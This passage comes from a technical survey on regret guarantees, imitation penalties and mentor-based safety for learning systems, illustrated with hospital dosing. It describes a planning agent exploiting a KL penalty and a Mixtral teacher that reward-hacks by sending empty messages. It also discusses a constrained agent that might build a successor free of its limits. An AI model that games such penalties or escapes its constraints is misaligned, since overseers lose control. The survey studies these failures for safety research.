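An agent that plans ahead can exploit this much further. For every hypothesis about how the clinician behaves, there is a slightly longer one in which she behaves the same way until some unprecedented event and then maximises the agent's reward by any means. Her records fit both equally well. If the extra description takes 30 bits, the imitator must give the longer hypothesis at least a billionth of the weight of the original. The agent can wait for the event and then start maximising reward. Its first such actions raise the weight of the longer hypothesis, so the imitator assigns more probability to further actions of this kind, and the total penalty for the rest of the agent's life stays at about 30 bits (21 in the units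 of the formula).

More data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

After something unprecedented, a Bayesian can't rule out that the clinician would now do anything at all, which gives a penalised agent more freedom. Golden Handcuffs relies on the same open-mindedness to make its agent more cautious: the agent calls a mentor because it can't rule out that rewards are about to become terrible.

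Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher, with a higher reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. Its total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed a fixed budget over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and an empty reply earned a safe reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the original model was likely to continue a silence once it had begun.

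A budget of 10 produced a weaker form of the same tendency. Staying within that budget roughly means that the original model would behave this way in at least one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who had said, "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model chose the original teacher over the trained one in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

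The experiment is good evidence that a penalised agent can adopt simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which real language models only resemble.

Later evidence also suggests that the penalty is weak protection. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model learned from an AI judge's scores under four different penalty weights. A stronger judge found similar exploitation of the first judge's flaws at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers, including those of GLM-4.5, now omit the penalty.

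Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description of the clinician assigns to it.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Description 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Description 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, and it asks the clinician for help the other 20% of the time. As long as the true description is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the clinician would. An agent that stays close to the imitator is then at least as close to the clinician, and it never does anything that she would never do. The probability of asking for help falls quickly enough over time that the sum of its cubes is finite. However, nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator, so no experiment supports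 the proposal. The proposal also lacks the capability theorem's guarantee that the agent will do about as well as its best mentor.

### What the mentors limit

A mentor-based agent can do better than its mentors. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. However pessimistic their agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time. They also expect gains on harder problems, because a 99% pessimistic agent would use patterns that are 99% certain given the evidence, and people often miss such patterns.

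Golden Handcuffs can block large improvements, though, because it can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. "A patient has recovered from this disease" may be as simple to describe as "a patient has died of this drug", so if none of the mentors can cure the disease, a large L would stop the agent from being the first to do so. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that formal methods can show that these mentors are safe. The choice of mentors therefore matters even more, because they set the limits on what the agent may try as well as the standard for its performance.

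The safety theorem also depends on mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over partway through someone else's plan. This could go wrong in the coin example if an observer is watching for proof that the coin is biased. Cohen and Hutter show that under their agent the observer is certain to become 99% sure eventually. Their safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to make the choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor almost always makes it. The agent has respected precedent, but it has also done nearly everything needed to convince the observer. In a hospital, a clinician who took over halfway through an unfamiliar treatment might make the fatal mistake because of what the agent had already done.

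If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would take" is a simple event, and a large enough L stops the agent from ever taking one. Human mentors have no short description, so with them the theorem covers simple catastrophes but not every departure from what they would do.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is uncomputable, because it weighs every possible program. Cohen and Hutter's approach can restrict the calculation to events that a program can recognise quickly, but the result is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which may already favour simple explanations in a similar way, could approximate the agent. They also acknowledge that experiments would then have to show whether any L gives both acceptable safety and useful performance.

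The other problem is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor. The theorem would rule this out only if a short program could recognise when an agent was building such a successor, and it is hard to see how to write one that would catch every form a successor might take.

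## What happens when other parties react to the system?

When other people react to what a system does, the system can have no regret and still do much worse than a reference policy would have done in its place. Ordinary regret, which Hedge and similar algorithms keep low, compares the system's choices with other choices in the same circumstances. This works for a weather forecaster, because the weather doesn't react to forecasts, but drivers, customers and attackers would have behaved differently under a different policy.

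### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, the system's payoffs are as follows (higher is better).

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| System cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| System defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the system plays 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the system's previous move. If the system always defects, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 10,004 in total. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and defects 9,999 times. Against those same moves, cooperating throughout would have earned 3, so the system has no ordinary regret. But if the system had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the system would have earned 30,000.

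A system that cooperates throughout has an ordinary regret of 20,000, or 2 a round, because defecting against the same 10,000 cooperative moves would have earned 50,000. It could not have earned that much against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

Any algorithm with low ordinary regret must defect almost all the time here. Whatever the other player does, cooperating earns at least 1 less than defecting in the same round, so regret is at least the number of rounds in which the system cooperates. Hedge's regret bound for two options is 59, which becomes 294 when payoffs run from 0 to 5. Hedge therefore cooperates in at most about 294 rounds on average and earns at most about 11,200.

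*Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar problem in a market where a seller can charge different customers different prices. Given how the buyers in the model respond, a seller who always charges different prices has no regret. But every no-regret seller earns strictly less on average than it could have.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different comparison. Policy regret is the system's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the best reference policy from the start, including everyone's reactions to that policy. Let ℓₜ depend on all the choices up to decision t, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the system's choices. Its policy regret is the expected value of

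$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(S_1,\dots,S_t)\;-\;\min_{\pi\in\text{panel}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi,\dots,\pi).$$

Always defecting against tit-for-tat has a policy regret of 19,996, while always cooperating has none. Policy regret equals ordinary regret if nobody reacts. Separate-state regret, which included the effect of the resistant bacteria in the hospital assistant's regret, is the same kind of comparison for physical consequences.

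Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its ordinary regret either by losing less or by making the alternatives lose more. Suppose an opponent responds to a certain action by giving every option a loss of 1 in the next round. An algorithm that repeats that action forever has almost no ordinary regret, but it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

### An opponent who never forgets

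No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. To prove this, Arora and colleagues use an opponent who sets all later losses according to the system's first choice. If there are two options, the system picks one of them first with a probability of at least ½. The opponent assigns a loss of 1 to every later decision if the system started with that option, and 0 if it started with the other. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected policy regret is at least about 5,000. The ordinary regret is zero, because both options always have the same loss from then on. Kosoy's proof about traps works the same way, with a state that the agent can't leave in place of this opponent.

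A less contrived opponent can defeat a particular algorithm by copying its calculations. If the opponent sets the loss of each option equal to the probability that Exp3 gives that option, Exp3 drifts towards choosing all the options equally often, and its total loss grows linearly. A player who always chose the same option against this opponent would have a total loss that grows sublinearly.

### Opponents with a limited memory

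Sublinear policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the system's last m choices. Tit-for-tat, for example, reacts only to the last one. Switching costs, such as retraining staff whenever a hospital changes its protocol, also depend on only one previous choice.

Arora and colleagues' method, mini-batching, adapts any bandit algorithm that has a regret bound against reacting opponents:

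1. Divide the run into batches of τ decisions, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, let the algorithm choose an option, and use that option for the whole batch.
3. At the end, report the average loss over the batch to the algorithm as if it were the loss from a single decision.

After the first m decisions of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current option, so the losses from then on are the same as if the system had always used that option.

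In batches of 22 rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns an average of 3 after a cooperative batch and 2.9 after a batch of defection. Defecting earns 1.2 after a cooperative batch and 1 after a batch of defection. Comparing batch averages therefore leads the algorithm to rate cooperating higher, although defecting looks better in any single round.

If the original algorithm's regret over J decisions is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

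$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by τ. The second is the loss from the first m decisions of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous option. Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. If R(J) is of order J^q, the best batch length is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and policy regret is of order T^(1/(2−q)). For example, an ordinary regret of order √T becomes a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

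| Decisions | √T | T^(2/3) | Batch length, T^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 22 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |

The constants matter in a short run. For Exp3 with three options and 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 2,600 if the opponent remembers one round and about 7,900 if it remembers five. If the designer knows m, the algorithm can ignore the first m losses in each batch, which makes the bound grow more slowly with m.

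The rate of T^(2/3) is the best possible in general. Feng and Loh (2018) proved this in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* for opponents with a memory of one round, even under full feedback. In their construction, the loss in each round depends on how good the previous choice was, plus 1 if the system has just switched. Full feedback helps no more than bandit feedback here, because the current losses of all the options reveal nothing about the options that the system did not choose a round earlier.

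Limiting an opponent's memory is harder when the opponent's own actions leave traces. In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018) study a hospital that audits whether staff look at patient records without a good reason. Staff may behave well for a while after the hospital catches someone. An employee who recalls only the last few audits might still behave in ways that remind him of older ones, so his memory would have no real limit. The paper instead assumes that the opponent forgets everything at regular intervals, as when one temporary employee replaces another. The hospital can then achieve low regret over a long run, but Blocki and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this in general.

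### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Since policy regret takes more into account, one might expect a system with low policy regret to have low ordinary regret too. Tit-for-tat is a counterexample, because a system must cooperate to keep one low and defect to keep the other low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the same conflict can arise with longer fixed memories. In their simplest case, the system chooses between A and B, and the opponent rewards it as follows:

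- ½ if it has chosen A three times in a row.
- 1 if it has chosen A twice and then B.
- 0 otherwise.

Always choosing A earns 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, the most possible. But in nearly every round B would have earned 1 instead of ½, so the ordinary regret is also about 5,000. A system with low ordinary regret has to choose B almost every time it has just chosen A twice, and then needs two rounds without reward before B can earn 1 again. It earns at most about 3,333, so its policy regret is at least 1,667.

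The conflict disappears when both sides use no-regret algorithms that are also stable, meaning that the other side's last few moves hardly affect the algorithm's probabilities. Hedge and Exp3 are both stable. If the opponent barely reacts to a few different moves, the comparison that ignores reactions is nearly right, and both kinds of regret grow roughly like √T. Tit-for-tat isn't stable because a single move can completely change what it does next.

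Parties can all have low policy regret and still earn less than they could have together, because policy regret is calculated by changing one party's policy at a time. For example, two copies of Hedge in the prisoner's dilemma both learn to defect and earn about 1 a round. Neither has much policy regret, because the other would have kept defecting whatever it did. Yet each would have earned 3 a round if their designers had made both cooperate.

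### Learning how the others react

A system can achieve regret below order T^(2/3) if the opponent's reactions follow a rule it can learn. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic and other factors, in games where each side sees only part of the situation. The paper's examples are human drivers who adapt to an automated car, traders who learn from an algorithm's past trades, and attackers who probe a security system. The simulations for automated lane-keeping leave out this kind of adaptation, so they can't show whether people would cut in more often in front of a car that always brakes for them.

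The theorem needs four main conditions:

- The opponent reacts to the system's last m policies by a fixed rule.
- The reaction changes smoothly, so that a small change in the system's policy can't cause a sudden large one.
- A short series of observations reveals enough about the hidden situation.
- The true description of the world and of the opponent is among those that the system considers.

The algorithm chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable description still consistent with the data. It plays that policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent can settle, and then collects data for up to twice as long as the previous limit. It stops early if the data contradict the description. Without this check, a policy based on a wrong description could stay in use for a large share of the run. A version of the theorem also covers opponents whose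 memory fades gradually.

No algorithm can improve on the √T rate, but the other factors in the bound are enormous. In a game with ten hidden situations, ten possible observations and three actions for each side, and ten steps per episode, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The planning step is also computationally hard, so for now the result mostly shows what is possible in principle.

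### Exploiting a system that minimises regret

An opponent who knows that a system minimises ordinary regret can profit from it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to an automated buyer. The item is worth ¼ to the buyer in half of the rounds, ½ in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The seller's best fixed price brings in an average of ¼ per round, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

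The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and almost always chooses the action with the best total so far, so the seller can earn more by giving the item away for 6,000 rounds and then charging 1.

| Value of the item | Gain while it is free | What the buyer does once the price is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¼ a round | Loses ¾ a round and stops buying after round 8,000 |
| ½ | ½ a round | Loses ½ a round and buys until the end |
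| 1 | 1 a round | Breaks even and buys until the end |

The seller earns 2,000 between rounds 6,000 and 8,000, when the buyer always buys, and another 2,000 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time. The total is 4,000. The buyer has no regret, since its early gains make up for its later losses and it does at least as well as if it had never bought.

With a more elaborate series of offers, the seller can take nearly all the value of the items, about 6,000 in this example. This works on any "mean-based" algorithm, one that rarely picks an option whose past average is clearly worse than another's. Hedge and Exp3 are both mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers. This may matter in practice, since Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on Bing bid roughly as no-regret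 learners would.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how far this extends to other games. They compared the opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent would earn by announcing a strategy, possibly random, to which the other player then responds as well as possible. An opponent can earn nearly this much against any no-regret learner, and sometimes far more against a mean-based one. In the following game, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

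| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle.

The opponent can get around this by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, while Middle's record falls by 1 every round. After the opponent switches to Bottom, Left's record soon falls below Right's. Middle is now the best reply, but it needs the whole second half to make up for its poor record. The learner therefore plays Right, and the opponent earns 2 a round until the end. A fraudster might exploit a payment filter in a similar way,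 by making months of honest purchases before the first theft.

### Swap regret

The learner in this game has no ordinary regret, because none of the three options would have earned much more than 0 over the whole run. But in the rounds where it played Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake. It considers all the decisions on which the system chose a given option a, finds the option b that would have been best on those decisions, and adds up the differences:

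$$\sum_{a}\;\max_{b}\sum_{t:\,\text{system chose }a}\bigl(\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(b)\bigr).$$

This resembles regret per group, with the system's own choices defining the groups. Over T rounds, the learner's swap regret is about T/2.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent facing a learner with sublinear swap regret can't earn more per round than the Stackelberg value plus an amount that shrinks to zero over time. Sublinear ordinary regret is enough if the learner has only two options or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the opponent's best long-run reply to a learner with low swap regret is to play the same Stackelberg strategy every round, so luring the learner first brings no lasting benefit. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some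 game in which an opponent can earn much more than the Stackelberg value.

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option, and each copy learns which option to use in place of the one assigned to it. The system then chooses its probabilities so that following the copies' advice would leave those probabilities unchanged. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives bounds under which this conversion multiplies regret by about the square root of the number of options. For 10,000 decisions, the bound on swap regret is about 360 with three policies and 8,300 with 300, so protection against manipulation is a reason to prefer a small panel.

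The protection can also take a long time to become useful. Hartline gives an example in which the learner only slightly prefers one option, say by 0.01 a round, while the opponent earns 1 whenever the learner picks the other. If the learner picked the wrong option half the time, its swap regret would be only 0.005 a round, but the opponent would earn 0.5 a round instead of 0. Games with private information, such as the sale in which only the buyer knows how much it values the item, need still stronger kinds of regret. Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer for that case that also has low regret against acting as if its value were lower. The seller can do no better against this buyer than by charging the best fixed price.

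Swap regret still does not account for how others would have reacted. Always defecting against tit-for-tat has no swap regret, although it earns a third of what cooperation would. A designer also cannot assume that everyone will keep using low-swap-regret algorithms. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player can gain by abandoning them while the other player keeps using them, unless both already earn close to their Stackelberg values.

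### Low regret and high prices

Cooperation between systems can be bad for everyone else. Hartline describes experiments in which pricing algorithms learned something like tit-for-tat and kept prices high, although nobody had programmed them to collude. He proposes counting a seller's behaviour as competitive if its swap regret per round tends to zero. Under this definition, a regulator could audit a seller's prices and sales without seeing its code or proving intent to collude.

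*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) introduced a statistical test of this kind, which passes sellers with low regret and fails those with at least twice the permitted amount. With ten possible prices, each used at least 5% of the time, and a permitted regret of 5% of the highest price, the test needs about 85 million sales to reach 95% confidence, ignoring constants. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes the requirement that sellers try every price. It also shows that ordinary regret is too weak a standard, because a rival could manipulate a seller that meets it into charging more than the competitive price. However, a seller can pass the test by pretending that its costs are higher than they are.

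Market prices can be high even when one seller has low swap regret. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller uses a low-swap-regret algorithm and a second seller chooses a pricing strategy that doesn't react to the first. Prices can then stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price, and neither seller gains by changing its strategy. An audit of the first seller alone would find nothing wrong. The second seller would be uncompetitive under Hartline's definition, so the regulator has to audit both.

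### What the definition has to specify

A regret limit for a system that deals with people should specify whose reactions count and over what period. Suppose the hospital's clinicians gradually stop checking the assistant's doses because the first few thousand were fine. Ordinary regret compares the assistant with the protocol as if these same inattentive clinicians had been using the protocol. Policy regret also accounts for how the clinicians would have behaved if they had used the protocol from the start, in which case they might have stayed alert.

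To measure policy regret, the hospital could use one policy on a whole ward for several months and ignore the first few weeks, as in mini-batching. If it instead picked a policy at random for each patient, the clinicians would react to the mixture, and the results would not show how they would behave under the protocol alone. But if 10,000 doses make up only 20 of these months-long periods, the hospital has 20 comparisons instead of 10,000, and a small difference between the policies would be hard to detect.

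In a market, the definition also has to include losses to people other than the system's owner and its opponent. If the hospital's assistant negotiated drug prices, its regret on the hospital's costs would not measure what other hospitals paid.

The hospital should assume that attackers know which algorithm it uses and will build up a misleading record if that helps them. Low swap regret is a sensible minimum for a system that learns while attackers watch. The definition should also specify the assumed length of an attacker's memory, since no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an attacker who remembers everything, and even COMPASS-Hedge's guarantee against the best policy assumes an adversary who reacts only mildly. Where an attacker could cause a catastrophe, the hospital needs a separate limit on what the system may do, regardless of its regret.

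## What happens when conditions change or the reference policies go out of date?

Ordinary regret compares a system with one policy for the whole run, so a system can have almost no regret after a change that has made its behaviour useless. Suppose policy A makes no mistakes in the first 5,000 decisions and fails on all of the next 5,000, while policy B does the reverse. Each loses 5,000. Hedge's regret bound for two policies over 10,000 decisions is 59, so a system that loses 5,059 meets it, although switching from A to B halfway would have lost nothing.

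Hedge does about this badly. After 5,000 decisions, B's weight is only about 10⁻⁵¹ of A's, and it takes the entire second half to catch up. Hedge loses about 30 in the first half and 4,970 in the second, for a regret of 0.5. *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2007) gives a similar example in which a driver's shortest route changes halfway. The efficient algorithms of the time never fully moved to the new route and ended up choosing between the two almost at random.

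### Letting the reference switch

A switching benchmark compares the system with the best sequence of reference policies that changes at most k times. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, showed how to compete with such sequences, and their best-known algorithm is Fixed Share. It updates the probabilities as Hedge does, then takes a small fraction α of the total and divides it equally among the N policies:

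$$p_{\text{new}}(i) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{Hedge}}(i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

No policy's probability can then fall below α/N. In the example, with α = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.096, Fixed Share starts to favour B about 70 decisions after the change and loses less than 100 in total.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that regret against any sequence with k switches is at most

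$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + k\ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term with k is the regret added by switching, because each new best policy may start from a probability of α/N. The next term is the regret added by sharing when nothing has changed. For one switch between two policies, the best settings give a bound of 241. For the hospital's three policies and 10,000 doses, the bounds are as follows.

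| Switches allowed | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 0 (Hedge) | 74 |
| 1 | 249 |
| 5 | 498 |
| 20 | 915 |
| 100 | 1,832 |

These bounds are close to the bound Hedge would have if it treated every sequence as a separate policy. With three policies and exactly five switches, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ sequences, and Hedge's bound is 479. Fixed Share's bound is within 19 of that, and it stores only three weights.

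In a stable hospital, however, the extra flexibility isn't worthwhile. Allowing one switch raises the bound by 175, so it improves the guarantee only if the best sequence with one switch would lose at least 175 less than the protocol. Since the protocol loses only 200, that sequence would have to lose 25 or less.

The designer also has to choose α, and the best choice depends on how many switches there will be. AdaNormalHedge doesn't require this number. One version of it adds a new copy of every policy at each decision, with no record, so that a policy's old failures don't count against it. Luo and Schapire prove that this version's regret against switching sequences is of order √(KL* ln(NT)), ignoring very slowly growing factors, where K is the number of segments between switches and L* is the best sequence's loss. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) instead uses a transformer,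 the type of neural network behind most language models, to control the sharing during the run.

Under bandit feedback, the best possible regret over T rounds with S switches among K options is of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithms. An older algorithm, Exp3.S, achieves this if the designer knows S. If S is unknown, no algorithm can achieve it for every S against an opponent who reacts to the algorithm's choices. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, proved that a single algorithm can achieve it for every S, without knowing S, when the losses are fixed in advance.

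Zhang's algorithm starts with a low learning rate and uses about half of its decisions, chosen at random, to test for periods of any length in which some option did better than the main learner. When the estimated improvement is large enough, the algorithm restarts the main learner at twice the learning rate. It never has to work out when conditions changed. But its regret bound includes a factor of log⁴ T, where T is the number of decisions, and this factor is about 7,200 for 10,000 decisions. With three options and one switch, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 3 trillion decisions, ignoring constants.

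### Low regret over every interval

Hazan and Seshadhri proposed a stricter measure, which this section calls interval regret. It is the system's largest regret over any unbroken stretch of decisions, compared with the best policy for that stretch alone. In the example with A and B, Hedge's interval regret is about 4,970 because of its performance in the second half.

Hazan and Seshadhri's method, Follow-the-Leading-History, starts a new copy of a learning algorithm at every decision. Each copy learns only from what happens after it starts, so after a change, a recently started copy has little or no outdated data to mislead it. A master algorithm shifts probability towards the copies that are performing well and gives each new copy a small share. After 10,000 decisions there would be 10,000 copies, so Hazan and Seshadhri also describe a version that keeps only about log T copies after T decisions.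 This multiplies the learner's part of the regret bound by a factor of order log T.

For ordinary losses, their bound grows at least like √T whatever the length of the interval. With 10,000 decisions, it gives no protection over periods shorter than about 100 decisions. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives a bound that depends on the interval's length. Its algorithm runs copies of a base algorithm on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, so no more than 14 are active at once in a run of 10,000. On an interval of length n, its regret is of order √n times a logarithm. The published constants are so large, though, that for a run of 10,000 decisions the bound exceeds the largest possible regret on every interval.

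Fixed Share has better constants if the designer chooses the longest interval that matters. For three policies, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' regret bound is 67 on intervals of up to 1,000 patients and 18 on intervals of up to 100. Reacting quickly allows more regret over a long run, because the regret from ten periods of 1,000 patients could add up to 670, compared with 74 for Hedge.

Some conflict between short and long periods is unavoidable. Panigrahy and Popat (2013), in *Optimal amortized regret in every interval*, prove that no algorithm can keep regret within a constant times √n on every interval of length n. But their algorithm does so on average, in the sense that for any division of the run into intervals, its total regret is at most a constant times the sum of the √n terms. They estimated the constant for runs of up to 2,000 decisions. For two policies and one change halfway through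 such a run, their estimate implies a regret of about 66, compared with a bound of 100 for Fixed Share.

The algorithm was also used to predict minute-by-minute price changes for five stocks over 189 trading days. It did better on average than other regret-based methods, but a standard forecasting model called ARIMA, which has no regret guarantee, did better still. Real changes often follow patterns that a forecaster can learn, and worst-case methods don't assume that any exist.

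A run with k switches consists of k + 1 intervals, so low regret on every interval also limits regret against switching sequences. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses this to derive bounds that don't require knowing the number or times of the switches. It also shows that relearning after each switch adds little regret when losses are strongly curved, like the café owner's squared error. Similarly, *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) derives bounds for a measure that gives recent losses more weight.

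A system can have low total regret and still do badly for a week, so a safety standard for changing conditions should limit interval regret as well as the total. For a finite panel, limiting interval regret also gives near-optimal regret against changing references. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail when decisions are points in a continuous space, such as the doses of several drugs. In the paper's example, a system with optimal interval regret has regret of order T^(3/5) over T decisions against a slowly moving reference, when √T is possible. For 10,000 decisions, these are about 250 and 100, ignoring constants. The paper also gives a method that closes the gap.

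Bandit feedback rules out this kind of protection. Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm with such feedback can guarantee regret of order n^(1−ε) on every interval of length n, for any ε above zero, even if the bound allows extra logarithmic factors. A system that seldom tries a policy can't reliably detect when that policy has improved. If the hospital gives the software's dose to one patient in 100 at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 100 patients will receive it.

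### Change that never stops

If conditions drift all the time, the natural benchmark is the best option at each moment. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) makes this benchmark workable by limiting the total change, V. V is the sum, over all steps in the run, of the largest change in any option's expected loss at that step.

One method is to restart an ordinary learning algorithm at regular intervals. Short intervals leave it too little time to learn, and long ones leave it relying on outdated data. With intervals of length b, learning adds about T/√b to total regret and drift adds about bV. Balancing the two gives a regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate for convex losses when the system observes noisy slopes of the loss function. For 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants, this gives the following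 figures.

| Total change, V | Decisions between restarts | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 464 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,150 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,640 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

If nothing changed, the regret would be about 100. A single jump like the one from A to B also has a V of 1, but Fixed Share handles it with a loss of less than 100. The same amount of change is harder to follow when it comes in steps too small to notice.

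Besbes and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is possible if V grows more slowly than T, and impossible if V grows in proportion to T. For example, suppose a coin toss before each decision determines whether A or B will fail. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, every system has an expected loss of 5,000 over 10,000 decisions, while choosing the better option each time would lose nothing.

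### When every reference fails

Switching between references doesn't help if none of them works under the new conditions. Suppose a new infection damages patients' kidneys, so that the usual doses build up to toxic levels, and all three reference policies predate the outbreak.

| Policy | Loss per 1,000 patients before | Loss per 1,000 patients during the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 24 | 520 |
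| Protocol | 20 | 500 |
| Older software | 31 | 600 |
| AI assistant | 26 | 505 |

The assistant's regret falls from 6 to 5 while its harm rises nearly twentyfold. If the protocol is also the best policy throughout the outbreak, a switching benchmark gives the same result. A careful audit before deployment couldn't have found this problem because, unlike the gene variant that all three references missed, it isn't in any earlier records. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor about unfamiliar cases, but that doesn't help if they are just as unfamiliar to the mentor.

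The hospital can detect the problem by tracking the losses themselves. If each loss is 0 or 1 and the protocol normally fails on 2% of patients, ten failures among 100 patients would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A limit on total harm could therefore trigger an alarm long before a measure of regret would. Staff still wouldn't know which dose to give, so the hospital would also need a plan that doesn't rely on the panel, such as stopping the drug and calling a kidney specialist.

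### Using data from a safe policy

An absolute limit is also useful before a new system starts work. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The user sets the highest acceptable risk, which the safe policy must already meet. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the safe policy, record its actions and any harm, and set some of the records aside for calibration.
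2. Train a new policy by any method.
3. Choose a cap β. Wherever the new policy would take an action more than β times as often as the safe policy, reduce its probability to β times the safe policy's. Then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Estimate the capped policy's risk from the calibration records, giving more weight to actions that it would take more often. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible loss.
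5. Start with a very low cap and raise it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Use the last cap that passed.

Suppose a safe policy gives a low dose to 90% of patients, a medium dose to 9% and a high dose to 1%. These doses cause harm in 1%, 3% and 20% of cases. A new policy would give them to 10%, 30% and 60% of patients. The last column shows the average estimate from 1,000 calibration records, including the imaginary one.

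| Cap | Low | Medium | High | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 23% | 68% | 9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 22% | 65% | 13% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
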